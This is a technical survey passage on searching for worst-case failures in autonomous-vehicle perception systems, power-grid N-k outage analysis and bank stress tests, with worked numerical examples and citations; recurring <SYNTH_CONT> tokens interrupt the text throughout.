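In a system with feedback, changing one component can make the test results for another outdated. Vin and colleagues suggest that engineers need to retest only the component that changed. That is enough when proofs cover every possible input to the other components, but generally not when those components have only been tested, because a new controller can drive the car into places where the detector receives different images. Engineers can check by recording the new inputs and retesting the detector on them, but this requires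 more full simulations.

Contracts can also divide a journey into scenarios. Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, combine the results for each scenario into a bound on the probability of an error, and apply this method to models of a taxiing aircraft and a small autonomous car. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) uses contracts for separately trained policies, but two contracts can be combined only if they share no events.

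### Components that fail together

Many designs rely on one component to catch another's mistakes. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 1 percent of obstacles, and the car crashes only if both miss. If their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 encounters. If each detector misses half of the obstacles the other misses, this happens 50 times as often.

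Components developed separately can still fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote versions of the same program. Faults appeared in 24 of the versions, and the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For learned models, *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that sharing training data often made failures fall on the same people. Building on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to specific tasks, did not always have this effect.

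Components can also share a fault that comes from outside them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration faults that shift the measured positions of objects while each sensor still appears healthy. Retraining one detector on different data would not fix a fault like this.

A common remedy is to combine different models, but this helps less than it would if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites one study of AI-written programs in which a majority vote among three versions cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining models achieved less than half the reliability gain expected from independent failures. This remedy also requires building and running several models instead of one.

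*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines "redundancy effectiveness" as the share of the expected gain that voting achieves. The same calculation works for the two detectors. Independence would cut the miss rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, but the actual rate falls only to 0.5 percent, so the effectiveness is about 51 percent.

The search must also look for scenes that both detectors miss. It can generate the camera and lidar data from the same scene, score the scene by whichever detector does better on it, and look for low scores. This takes more computation than searching one detector's inputs, but separate searches might find many errors in each detector without finding a scene that both miss.

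### Too many combinations

Making each of two detectors either perfect or always wrong gives four versions of a system. With n components, there are 2ⁿ versions. Apollo, Baidu's driving system, contains 18 learned models according to *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021), so it would have 262,144 versions. Running each version under 10,000 conditions at one second per run would take 83 years.

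If a better component never made the system worse, two versions would be enough, because any condition that was safe with every component wrong would be safe with any mixture of right and wrong components. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) uses a similar assumption to choose models for one module at a time. However, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that improving one model can make a whole system worse, even after engineers retrain the models that use its output. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* gives an example from image captioning. Correcting the object detector's mistakes produced a caption about a person holding a teddy bear, although the detector had not reported a person.

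Replacing one component at a time takes little work, but it can miss problems. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, tested an investment program that estimates the state of the market, generates possible returns and then chooses a portfolio. Giving the generator the true market state made no detectable difference to the program's results. But the generator lost most of the information it received, so this did not show that the original estimates were good enough. Alzahrani treats such a result as unresolved until someone has also replaced the later component.

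Another option is to test some or all combinations and fit a simple model to the results. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five optional parts of a language-model agent. A model that adds up a separate effect for each part explained 92 percent of the variation in average scores. Such a model has only six unknowns, so in principle fitting it takes far fewer than 32 tests. But tool use alone accounted for most of the variation, and some parts that were harmful in one combination helped in another. A model that predicts average scores well can still miss the rare combination that causes a crash.

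A more practical compromise is to start with every component perfect and make at most two wrong at a time. With 18 components, this takes 172 versions and 20 days instead of 83 years, but it misses failures that need three or more errors. For example, a car that brakes if its camera, radar or lidar detects an obstacle will fail to brake only if all three miss it. Engineers who know that these three back each other up can add one version in which all three are wrong, which takes less than three more hours.

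## Finding the worst set of outages in a power grid

Power-grid planners have the same problem with combinations, but with thousands of components instead of 18. Their basic rule, N-1, requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any one of its N components, such as a line or a generator. At a millisecond per check, checking the loss of each line in a test grid with 4,135 lines takes about four seconds. Checking every pair takes 2.4 hours, and checking every set of three takes 136 days. Checking all of the roughly 1.2 × 10¹³ sets of four would take 385 years.

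Planning standards go somewhat beyond N-1. TPL-001, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) planning standard for the United States and much of Canada, also requires planners to study selected double failures, such as the loss of two circuits on the same towers, or a second loss after operators have adjusted the grid to a first. Planners must examine some more extreme events too, such as the loss of a whole substation, but the grid doesn't have to withstand them. In a report cited by Sundar, Misra and colleagues (2019) in *Credible Interdiction for Transmission Systems*, NERC sees value in searching for larger sets of outages as long as they are "credible", but it doesn't define the word.

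### The attacker and the operator

An N-k contingency is the loss of k of a grid's N components. To find the worst one without checking them all, engineers set up a two-player interdiction problem. An attacker removes k lines, then an operator adjusts the generators and, if necessary, cuts off some demand. The operator minimizes the demand cut off, called the load shed, and the attacker chooses the lines that make this minimum as large as possible. The attacker can represent a saboteur or a storm, and the same formulation could be used to choose which members of a group of AI agents to compromise.

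Here the system under test is the grid with its operator, and the disturbance is the set of removed lines. The safety margin can be the amount of load shedding a planner would tolerate minus the amount that occurs.

A bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect. Let x be 1 for a line the attacker removes and 0 for any other. At bus i, write g for generation, d for demand and s for load shed, and let f be the flow on a line. The problem is

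$$\max_{x:\ \sum x_{ij}=k}\ \ \min_{f,\theta,g,s}\ \sum_i s_i$$

where the operator must respect

$$f_{ij}=b_{ij}(\theta_i-\theta_j)(1-x_{ij}),\qquad |f_{ij}|\le t_{ij}(1-x_{ij})$$

$$g_i+s_i-d_i=\text{flow out of } i-\text{flow into } i,\qquad 0\le g_i\le \bar g_i,\qquad 0\le s_i\le d_i$$

The flow on a working line is proportional to the difference in phase angle θ between its ends, which is how far the alternating voltage at one end runs ahead of the voltage at the other. The factor b is larger for lines with lower impedance, t is the most power a line can carry without overheating, and ḡ is the most a generator can produce.

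Power flow in a real grid is nonlinear. *Probabilistic N-k Failure-Identification for Power Systems* (Sundar, Coffrin and colleagues, 2017) lists the three assumptions behind the linear version: lines have little resistance compared with their reactance, phase angles at the two ends of a line are close, and the voltage at every bus stays at its nominal value. The linear equations therefore omit reactive power, which moves back and forth without doing useful work but which operators rely on to control voltage.

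Suppose three lines of equal impedance feed a 90 MW load, with limits of 50, 40 and 30 MW. Each carries 30 MW. If the 50 MW line fails, the other two have 70 MW of capacity between them, but they share the flow equally, so neither can carry more than 30 MW. The operator serves 60 MW and sheds 30 MW. If the 40 MW line fails, the operator also sheds 30 MW. If the 30 MW line fails, the operator sheds only 10 MW, because each of the others can carry 40 MW.

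### Replacing the operator's problem by its dual

A standard solver can't directly handle a minimization inside a maximization. One way around this is to replace the operator's minimization with its dual. Every linear minimization has a dual, which is a maximization with the same optimal value, so the replacement turns the whole search into a single maximization that a standard solver can handle. Each dual variable measures how much loosening one constraint would improve the operator's result. For a line's limit, this is the load the operator could save with one more megawatt of capacity on that line.

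The dual contains products of a price λ and the attacker's choice x, which are not linear. If no price can exceed some number U, a new variable w can replace each product:

$$0\le w\le Ux,\qquad \lambda-U(1-x)\le w\le\lambda$$

These inequalities force w to be 0 when x is 0 and λ when x is 1.

Most of the difficulty lies in choosing U, the cap on the prices of line limits. One more megawatt of capacity can save more than one megawatt of load, so U = 1 can be too low. After the loss of the 50 MW line, for example, raising the limit of the 30 MW line to 31 MW lets both remaining lines carry 31 MW, which saves 2 MW of load. With U = 1, this outage would appear to cut off 20 MW of load instead of 30 MW. A very large U avoids this error but makes the problem slow to solve. *A Scalable Lower Bound for the Worst-Case Relay Attack Problem* (Johnson and Dey, 2021) reviews earlier methods based on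 the dual, which had handled at most 48 buses.

Johnson and Dey dropped the rule that flow follows phase angles, so the operator can route power freely within the line limits. Then no dual variable exceeds 1. In the example, the operator could send 40 MW down one remaining line and 30 MW down the other, and shed only 20 MW. Because this extra freedom can only reduce the load shed, the answer is a lower bound on the worst case. On 16 networks of up to 6,468 buses, this bound was almost always as good as the best they could get by guessing U, the limit on the dual variables, and they obtained it about 150 times faster.

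### Taking turns with cutting planes

The alternative is to keep the two players separate. The attacker proposes a set of lines, and the operator's problem gives the load shed ŝ and the flows f̂ that remain. The algorithm then adds a "cut", a linear limit on what any other set could cost:

$$\text{load shed}(x)\le \hat s+\sum |\hat f_{ij}|\,x_{ij}$$

Losing another line increases the load shed by at most the power that line was carrying. The attacker next proposes the set with the highest remaining limit on load shed. The search stops when no limit is meaningfully above the worst load shed found so far.

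Suppose the power station in the example also feeds a 35 MW town and a 70 MW town, each over a single line, and k = 1. The attacker first tries the small town's line, which gives a loss of 35 MW. The resulting cut limits the loss to at most 35 + 30 = 65 MW for each of the three parallel lines and 105 MW for the large town's line. The attacker next tries the large town's line, which gives a loss of 70 MW. No other line can give a loss of more than 65 MW, so the search stops after testing two of the five lines and correctly identifies the large town's line as the worst outage.

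The cut isn't always valid, however, and can exclude the worst set. Power divides among lines according to their impedance, so losing one line can push power onto a weaker one and force the operator to shed more load than the lost line carried. This is a form of Braess' paradox. Raising the coefficient of every line outside the tested set to the grid's total demand makes the cut valid, but it then rules out only the set just tested.

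The shortcut has worked well in practice. In *Exact and Heuristic Approaches for the Stochastic N-k Interdiction in Power Grids* (2024), Sundar, Mastin and colleagues compared the cuts with the exact dual method on a 73-bus test grid, and both gave the same load shed for every k from 1 to 10. The cuts took one minute against the dual method's 14 at k = 1, but 103 minutes against 40 at k = 6. In the 2017 work, Sundar and colleagues also checked every possible set of two, three or four lines on grids with 14 and 24 buses and found that the cuts had missed nothing.

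### Likely, local and cascading outages

The worst set of outages may be too improbable to be worth spending money on. The 2017 method therefore scores each set by multiplying the load shed by the probability that all k lines fail together. A set that sheds 1,000 MW with a probability of one in 10,000 scores 0.1 MW, so it ranks below one that sheds 300 MW with a probability of one in 1,000, which scores 0.3 MW. The highest-scoring set adds the most to the expected load shed. It need not be the most likely failure, and its score is not the probability that it will occur.

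The calculation assumes that lines fail independently, which is reasonable once the planner has fixed the storm's strength at each line. If the strength is unknown, this assumption would understate the chance of losing neighboring lines together. Sundar and colleagues also rescored the sets with nonlinear power flow. For three outages on a 73-bus grid, the set found with the linear model scored 15.5 MW, while a different set, found with a closer approximation of the nonlinear equations, scored 19.2 MW.

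The 2024 version starts after a storm has disabled four to six components in one region. It searches for the k further component failures that cause the most load shed on average over 200 such storms. For k = 1, the worst failure causes an average of 152 MW of load shed. When Sundar and colleagues used a single averaged storm instead, they found a component whose failure causes an average of only 31 MW. The difference between the two approaches shrank to 1 percent by k = 10.

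Another way to define "credible" is by geography. The 2019 work restricts the attacker either to lines within a circle, to represent an earthquake, or to lines that connect to one another, to represent the irregular path of a tornado. On a simplified 240-bus model of the western US grid, confining six outages to one area roughly halved the worst load shed. These limits suit physical damage but not hacking. Johnson and Dey point to the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, in which intruders took over a control interface and cut power to about 225,000 customers. A list of the worst sets would also help such intruders, so publishing it needs a separate decision.

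None of these variants simulates a cascade, in which one failure triggers the next. Random search can look for sets of outages that start one, and it needs only a simulator. Suppose removing 64 random lines causes a cascade, but only four of those lines are needed to cause it. The search tries random halves of the 64 until one still causes a cascade, then halves that set in the same way, until only the four lines remain. On average it takes about 18 tries to get from 64 lines to 32, 20 to reach 16, 26 to reach 8 and 70 to reach 4, or about 130 simulations in all. The resulting set may not be the worst one, but repeating the search from other random sets can find others.

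### When the first outages cause more

In the three-line example, the operator has time to shed load before anything else happens, but protection equipment may act sooner. After the 50 MW line fails, each remaining line carries 45 MW. That exceeds both lines' limits, so both trip and the whole 90 MW load loses power. The table gives the load shed for each initial loss under different assumptions about what follows.

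| Line lost | Operator acts first | One round of trips, then the operator | Trips continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 30 MW | 90 MW | 90 MW |
| 40 MW | 30 MW | 40 MW | 90 MW |
| 30 MW | 10 MW | 40 MW | 90 MW |

If the 40 MW line fails, only the 30 MW line trips at first. An operator who intervenes at that point can still serve 50 MW. Otherwise, all 90 MW flows onto the last line, which also trips.

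In *A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with Induced Failures*, Chio, Sundar and colleagues (2026) added induced failures to the search. After the attacker removes k lines, a response model determines which other lines trip, and the operator then sheds load on the remaining network. The basic response model spreads any imbalance over the generators, calculates the flows once and trips every line above its limit. It allows only one round of trips, so it can underestimate a cascade. It can also overestimate one, because real lines often tolerate a moderate overload for minutes.

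They ran both models on 18 test grids of 14 to 4,661 buses, with 1 to 8 initial outages. Load shed was on average 60.8 percent larger than in the standard model, and 135.6 percent larger under heavy load. The gap was widest for small k:

| Initial outages | Extra load shed, normal load | Extra load shed, heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 161.5% | 423.3% |
| 8 | 24.6% | 54.6% |

Chio and colleagues explain that the standard model has fewer choices at small k. Part of the gap also arises because only the response model counts the trips. In the three-line example, both models can choose the 50 MW line, and the load shed triples only because of this difference in counting. Running the response model on the sets chosen by the standard model would separate the effect of counting trips from the benefit of choosing better lines.

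Only about half of the lines in the standard model's worst set were also among the initial outages in the new model's set. For three outages on the 240-bus grid, the two sets had two lines in common. The standard model estimated that its set would shed 20,933 MW of load, or 14.5 percent of demand, while the new model found a set that would shed 36,228 MW, or 25.1 percent. A planner who reinforced only the lines in the standard model's set would leave one line in the more damaging set unprotected.

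### Why the response model can be a black box

Chio and colleagues first wrote the tripping rules into the operator's problem, which made it too slow to solve within the 30-minute limit for grids above 300 buses. Calculating the trips separately kept running times close to those of the standard model. They justify the separation with a lemma showing that both versions can produce the same cuts if the extra failures depend only on the attacker's choice and the operator's problem is deterministic.

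The proof uses the fact that once the attacker has chosen the lines, only one list of trips is possible. Both versions then solve the same load-shedding problem, and the coefficients of the cut come from the flows in its solution. How the program obtained the list makes no difference, so a detailed simulator can supply it.

But the lemma proves only that the cuts are the same in both versions, not that they are correct. In the grid with two extra towns, the search again tries the small town's line and then the large town's line, neither of which makes another line trip. It again calculates that removing a parallel line can cause a loss of at most 65 MW, and stops with 70 MW as its answer. This time the answer is wrong, because removing the 50 MW line now causes a loss of 90 MW. The cut includes the 30 MW on the line the attacker removes but not the 30 MW on each of the two lines that trip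 afterwards.

Chio and colleagues write that the separation preserves the guarantees of the original algorithm, but they used the flow-based cuts, which carry no guarantee even in the standard model. Their two versions agree closely, but both rely on these cuts and could miss the same worse set of outages. For k = 1, checking every line would show whether they missed one, with little computation. Any missed set would make the reported load shed too low, which weakens the claim to have found the worst case more than the finding that induced failures matter.

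Requiring trips to depend only on the attacker's choice is also restrictive. In a real grid they depend on demand, generation and protection settings at that moment, so a planner has to fix these and repeat the search for other conditions. The method also requires the operator to wait until the trips are over, but in a slow cascade, operators act between trips, and their actions change which lines trip. The two versions sometimes disagreed because a flow was so close to a line's limit that rounding decided whether the line tripped.

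Chio and colleagues tried a detailed simulator as the response model on a version of the 240-bus grid. It gave about 13 percent more load shed than the basic response model for both one and two outages. The search for two outages took 1.8 hours instead of four minutes, and they did not search for larger sets. They also did not let the attacker split the grid into separate parts, which the simulator could not handle.

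### A blackout these models would miss

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. In March 2026, ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the final report of an expert panel, which attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and generators that disconnected (ENTSO-E, 2026). The blackout was the first in the continental European grid to involve a cascade of generator disconnections with rising voltage, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

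POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the final report's sequence of events. In the half hour before the collapse, power swung back and forth across the grid twice. Operators damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. From 12:32, large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Because many ran at a fixed ratio of reactive to active power, they also absorbed less reactive power, which raised the voltage further. Overvoltage protection then disconnected 355 MW near Granada, soon followed by the loss of 727 MW near Badajoz and 928 MW elsewhere. Each loss removed more reactive power absorption and pushed the voltage higher. The grid lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in 78 seconds, and within seconds Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe.

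A line-outage model with linear power flow can't reproduce this chain, because it fixes the voltage at its nominal value and leaves out reactive power. The voltage on the 400 kV network rose above 435 kV, about 9 percent over nominal. Letting the attacker remove generators as well as lines would not help much. Spain had been exporting about 5 GW that morning, so the operator in a linear model could probably have made up for losing 2.5 GW of generation by cutting exports, without shedding any load.

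These models also assume that load shedding is a reliable remedy. In the blackout, automatic load shedding started but failed to stop the collapse. When voltage is too high, disconnecting customers can raise it further, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power.

Nonlinear power flow addresses some of these limitations. *Vulnerability Analysis of Power Systems* (Kim, Wright and colleagues, 2015) models an attacker who raises the impedance of lines, and scores the damage by how far voltages move from nominal. An attack that leaves the grid with no workable operating point gets an infinite score. Kim and colleagues point out that some reformulations that combine the attacker's and operator's problems into one exclude these attacks, because they require the operator's problem to have a solution. But their model assumes that generators hold their voltage constant, and in the 2025 Iberian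 blackout, several conventional generators in Spain delivered less than 75 percent of the reactive power required of them at critical moments (pv magazine, *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout*, 2026). The method also compares steady states, so it can't follow a collapse second by second.

The black-box response model of Chio and colleagues is a better starting point, since a dynamic simulator with voltage and protection equipment can replace the simple tripping rule. The searcher would have to vary solar output, voltage and protection settings as well as outages, and replace the linear model of the operator. The simulator would also need accurate settings. According to pv magazine, many renewable plants disconnected before the voltage reached the specified thresholds, some because their owners had set the protection below the regulatory limits. A simulator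 with the official settings would have shown those plants still connected. Better data may not be available, because several plant owners had no fault records and local grid operators had no production data for generators below 1 MW, so the panel could not explain some of the disconnections even after the event.

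## Finding the worst plausible shock for a bank

A grid planner can limit the search by counting failed lines. That doesn't work for a bank, because share prices, interest rates and exchange rates move every day, and the damage depends on how far they move and in what combination. Banks and their supervisors therefore run stress tests, which calculate what a bank would lose if its risk factors (the market and economic variables that affect its losses) moved in a particular way. A committee usually chooses the moves, such as a 3 percent fall in GDP.

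The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, requires stress scenarios to be plausible and severe, and to suggest ways of reducing risk. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) describes two ways a hand-picked scenario can fall short. It may be so implausible that managers can't tell whether to act on the result, or whoever chose it may have overlooked an equally plausible scenario that would do far more harm, often because nothing like it has happened before. The paper proposes defining a region of plausible moves and searching all of it for the largest loss.

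### Measuring plausibility

Counting standard deviations for each factor separately ignores the links between them. If shares and corporate credit usually fall together, a fall in both is more plausible than a fall in one and a rise in the other. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

$$d(r)=\sqrt{(r-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(r-\mu)}$$

Here r lists the moves, μ their averages and Σ their variances and covariances. With a single factor, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. With two factors that move z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their averages and have correlation ρ, it becomes

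$$d^2=\frac{z_1^2-2\rho z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

When two factors have a correlation of 0.5, a shock in which both fall by three standard deviations is at distance 3.46. If one falls by three and the other rises by three, the distance is 6.

Now suppose the average moves are zero and the bank's loss is proportional to the moves, so that holdings w lose −wᵀr. The largest loss within distance k lies on the edge of the region, at a point where no small step along the edge increases the loss. There, −w must point in the same direction as Σ⁻¹r, so r is a negative multiple of Σw. Choosing the multiple that puts r at distance k gives

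$$r^*=-k\,\frac{\Sigma w}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}},\qquad \text{loss}=k\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$$

The square root is the standard deviation of the bank's profit. For a linear portfolio, the worst loss is therefore k standard deviations, and the search is useful mainly for identifying the moves that cause it.

Suppose a bank holds 100 million in shares, with a standard deviation of 2 percent, and 50 million in credit, with a standard deviation of 1 percent, and the correlation between them is 0.5. In percentage units, the variances are 4 and 1 and the covariance is 1, so Σw is (450, 150) and wᵀΣw is 100 × 450 + 50 × 150 = 52,500. The square root of this is 229, so the portfolio's standard deviation is 2.29 million. The first row of the table shows the worst case within distance 3.

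| Shock | Shares | Credit | Distance | Loss (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | −5.9% | −2.0% | 3 | 6.9 |
| Both fall 3 standard deviations | −6% | −3% | 3.46 | 7.5 |
| Shares fall 3, credit unchanged | −6% | 0% | 3.46 | 6.0 |
| Shares fall 3, credit follows as expected | −6% | −1.5% | 3 | 6.8 |

Moving both factors by three standard deviations causes a larger loss than the worst case, but only because that shock is less plausible. In the last two rows, a committee specifies one factor and has to fill in the rest. Breuer and colleagues prove that the most plausible choice is to set each remaining factor to its expected value given the specified ones. Leaving credit unchanged instead makes the scenario less plausible and understates the loss.

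### Losses that are not proportional to the shock

Options and loans can lose little in a small shock but a great deal in a large one. Studer, in *Market risk computation for nonlinear portfolios*, introduced "maximum loss" as the worst result within a set of scenarios called the trust region. He showed how to calculate it efficiently when the loss is a quadratic function of market moves, and approximated other portfolios by a series of quadratic functions. Repeating the calculation for larger and larger regions produces a path of worst cases.

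Breuer and colleagues applied a worst-case search to a simulated portfolio of 100 loans of 10,000 euros each. In one version the customers borrowed euros, and in another they borrowed Swiss francs and had to convert euros to repay them. The risk factors were GDP, interest rates and the exchange rate. The table compares a 3 percent fall in GDP, at distance 5.42 in their model, with the worst case at the same distance.

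| Loans | Expected profit (euros) | GDP falls 3% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francs, weaker borrowers | 16,001 | 15,950 | −98,101 |
| Francs, stronger borrowers | 15,999 | 15,870 | −95,591 |
| Euros, weaker borrowers | 16,000 | 14,249 | 13,291 |
| Euros, stronger borrowers | 16,000 | 15,811 | 15,626 |

A sharp rise in the franc reduces profit on the franc loans by about 11 percent of the amount lent, more than the 8 percent the bank must hold as capital. For the euro loans, the GDP scenario comes close to the worst case. A committee testing franc loans would almost certainly consider the franc's exchange rate, so the comparison overstates the advantage of the search.

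The worst case can also change direction as the search region grows. For the financially stronger borrowers with franc loans, the worst case within distance 4 is a weaker franc, which reduces the euro value of the bank's interest margin and lowers expected profit to 13,859 euros. Within distance 6, it is a much stronger franc, which makes borrowers default and produces an expected loss of 135,203 euros. A bank that searched only the smaller region would protect itself against a weaker franc and miss the loss from a much stronger one.

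Testing one factor at a time would also miss part of the potential loss. For the weaker borrowers with franc loans at distance 4, the exchange rate alone causes 65 percent of the worst-case loss, and the other factors cause less than 1 percent on their own. The remaining third occurs only when the factors move together.

### What one radius means with more factors

In a normal distribution with two factors, 99 percent of the probability lies within distance 3 of the mean, but with ten factors only about 47 percent does. The squared distance is a sum with one term per independent factor, and each term averages 1. With two factors the sum averages 2, so it rarely exceeds 9, the square of 3. With ten factors it averages 10, so it exceeds 9 more than half the time.

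Studer's early work defined the region by its probability instead of its radius. A region that holds 95 percent of the probability has a radius of 2.4 with two factors and 4.3 with ten. If a risk manager adds eight factors unrelated to the shares and credit in the example, the worst loss rises from 5.6 to 9.8 million, although the bank is the same. Breuer and colleagues describe two managers who test the same bond portfolio, the first with 150 points on various yield curves and exchange rates and the second with 310. At 95 percent, the second manager's maximum loss is 1.4 times the first's.

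They recommend fixing the radius so that irrelevant factors don't affect the result, but the region then no longer has a fixed probability. This matters little for a linear portfolio with normally distributed factors. The chance of losing more than 6.9 million is 0.13 percent however many factors the model contains, because most outcomes outside the region are unusual in ways that barely affect the bank. For the franc loans, the radius has no such simple interpretation, and choosing it is a matter of judgment.

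### The likeliest shock that causes a given loss

A bank may prefer to start from the loss that would ruin it and look for the likeliest way to suffer it. Banks call this a reverse stress test. It is the search for the most likely failure, with failure defined as a loss of at least ℓ. For a linear portfolio and a normal distribution the answer is

$$r=-\ell\,\frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top\Sigma w}$$

For a loss of 7.5 million, the formula gives falls of 6.4 percent in shares and 2.1 percent in credit, at a distance of 3.27. This shock is 1.9 times as likely as moving both factors by three standard deviations, which causes the same loss. *The quickest way to lose the money you cannot afford to lose* solves a similar problem with a maximum-entropy method.

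This is useful to clearing houses, which guarantee trades between banks, because regulations require them to hold enough money for "extreme but plausible" scenarios. *Analytical scores for stress scenarios* (Cohort, Corbetta and Laachir, 2021) scores a hand-made scenario by dividing its likelihood by that of the most likely shock with the same loss. In an example with two factors, a scenario that moves both by three standard deviations scores 1/1.9, or 0.53.

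One test applied six scenarios for European government bonds to 264 small portfolios, each of which bought one bond and sold another. All six scenarios moved the yields of top-rated bonds and of bonds in general in the same direction, so none covered the main danger to such a portfolio, which is that the yields move apart. Adding four scenarios with opposite moves raised the average score from 0.42 to 0.53. For one portfolio, the new worst scenario caused 2.2 times the loss of the old one and was about 19 times as likely.

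### Limits on whole distributions

So far, a scenario has been one set of moves. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints*, let the searcher choose a whole distribution of moves instead. The search looks for the distribution with the highest expected loss among those close enough to the nominal distribution. They measure closeness by relative entropy:

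$$D(Q\|P)=\int q(r)\,\ln\frac{q(r)}{p(r)}\,dr$$

where p is the nominal density and q the searcher's. Suppose a bank loses 50 million if a large borrower defaults, with a probability of 1 percent. Raising that probability to 10 percent costs 0.1 ln(10) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.99), or about 0.14. A searcher with that limit can therefore raise the expected loss from 0.5 to 5 million.

In general, the worst distribution gives more weight to outcomes with higher losses L(r):

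$$q(r)=\frac{p(r)\,e^{\theta L(r)}}{E_p[e^{\theta L}]}$$

The searcher raises θ until the relative entropy reaches the limit. For the bank with shares and credit, a limit of 4.5 moves the average outcome to −5.9 and −2.0 percent and leaves the standard deviations and correlation unchanged. The expected loss is 6.9 million, the same as the loss in the worst case within distance 3. For linear portfolios and normal distributions, an entropy limit of D gives the same expected loss as the worst case within distance √(2D).

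The method can fail when the nominal distribution has heavy tails, as market returns often do, and losses have no upper limit. Moving a tiny amount of probability far into the tail can then raise the expected loss without bound. A loan portfolio does not have this problem because a bank cannot lose more than it lent.

### When correlations change in a crisis

All these calculations rely on a distribution estimated mostly from ordinary times, but in a crisis, assets that normally move separately often fall together. In the model of Breuer and colleagues, a 3 percent fall in GDP is 5.42 standard deviations from the average. In a normal distribution, that would happen about once in 30 million years, but many European economies shrank by more than 3 percent in 2009 and again in 2020.

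How much the correlation matters depends on what the bank holds. If the correlation between shares and credit rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the worst loss at distance 3 rises only from 6.9 to 7.4 million. But if the bank hedges its 100 million in shares by betting against 200 million of credit, the worst loss is 2.7 million at a correlation of 0.9 and 6.0 million at 0.5. A bank with hedges should therefore worry about falling correlations as well as rising ones.

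One reply is to include the error in the search. *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) defines the risk of a wrong distribution as the highest expected loss over all distributions close to the estimated one. Changing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a relative entropy of only 0.42, well within a limit of 4.5. But the expected loss of a linear portfolio depends only on the average moves, so changing the correlation doesn't increase it. The search will change the correlation only if the loss is nonlinear, for example if the bank counts only losses above 5 million.

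*Bounding Wrong-Way Risk in CVA Calculation* addresses the risk that a trading partner defaults just when it owes the bank the most. The method keeps the separate models of market prices and defaults, and searches over the ways they could depend on each other. The worst case can be far too pessimistic without a limit on this search, so the method adds one based on relative entropy.

Both replies are useful, but someone still has to decide how far the dependence could plausibly change, and data from calm periods are little help with that. A bank can at least repeat the search with several correlations, including some from past crises, and see whether the worst case changes.

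### Stretching ordinary data into extreme scenarios

In *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, Deo (2026) proposes a way to create extreme scenarios from ordinary observations. Large-deviations theory is the mathematics of very rare events. Under its assumptions, if a very large loss occurs, the risk factors almost certainly lie near the most likely combination that could have caused it. Deo's method makes large losses more common while preserving that combination.

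Each observation is a list of positive numbers z, such as losses on different insured objects. The method chooses a factor s above 1 and replaces each number by

$$z_j\,s^{\kappa_j},\qquad \kappa_j=\frac{\ln(1+z_j)}{\max_i\ln(1+z_i)}$$

With s = 2, the observation (8, 2) becomes (16, 2.8), so the larger number doubles and the smaller one grows by about 40 percent. The method stretches every observation this way and keeps those whose total loss exceeds the chosen threshold. If a stretch turns a probability into roughly its square root, an event expected once in 1,000 observations would appear about 32 times in the same number.

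Deo tested the method on two simulated networks. In the first, 30 reinsurers shared the losses on ten objects. Deo mainly compared the method with a Gaussian copula, which gives each factor its correct individual distribution but links the factors as a normal distribution would. Losses in the true model exceed a certain level once in 1,000 draws, so about 100 of 100,000 draws from the Gaussian copula should have exceeded it, but none did. Deo's method closely reproduced the distribution of extreme losses using at most 1,000 observations. The second network contained 30 banks and 20 risk factors. At the one-in-100 level, the method was more accurate than the copula whether the banks were all connected, linked through one hub or divided into a core and a periphery.

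These results are good evidence against using Gaussian copulas for extreme losses, but weaker evidence for the new method. Deo generated the data from a model with strong links between extreme values, which the Gaussian copula cannot reproduce, and did not compare the method with a copula that can. Deo also did not test the method on real bank data. If a crisis creates links that are absent from the original observations, stretching those observations will not reveal them.

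### The worst shock for a network of banks

A bank that could survive a shock on its own may still fail if other banks stop paying what they owe it. *Worst-Case Contagion in Financial Networks* (Calafiore, Della Rossa and Proskurnikov, 2026) searches for the asset price changes that leave the most debt between banks unpaid. In its model, each bank pays what it owes if it can and otherwise divides what it has among its creditors. The search allows price changes up to a total size ε and doesn't need an assumed probability distribution for them.

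Their simplest example has two banks that owe each other 1 unit and have 0.6 units each from outside the network. Only the first bank holds the risky asset. If its value falls by up to 0.6, both banks can still pay in full. If it falls by 1.2, the first bank owes outsiders 0.6 more than it has. It receives 1 from the second bank, so it can pay back only 0.4, leaving 0.6 unpaid. The 0.4 is just enough for the second bank to pay in full.

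If the value falls any further, the second bank can no longer pay in full. The first bank then receives less and pays less, which reduces what the second bank can pay, and so on. In the end, the first bank pays nothing and the second pays 0.6, so unpaid debt jumps from 0.6 to 1.4. A supervisor who tested a fall of 1.2 would have no warning of this jump.

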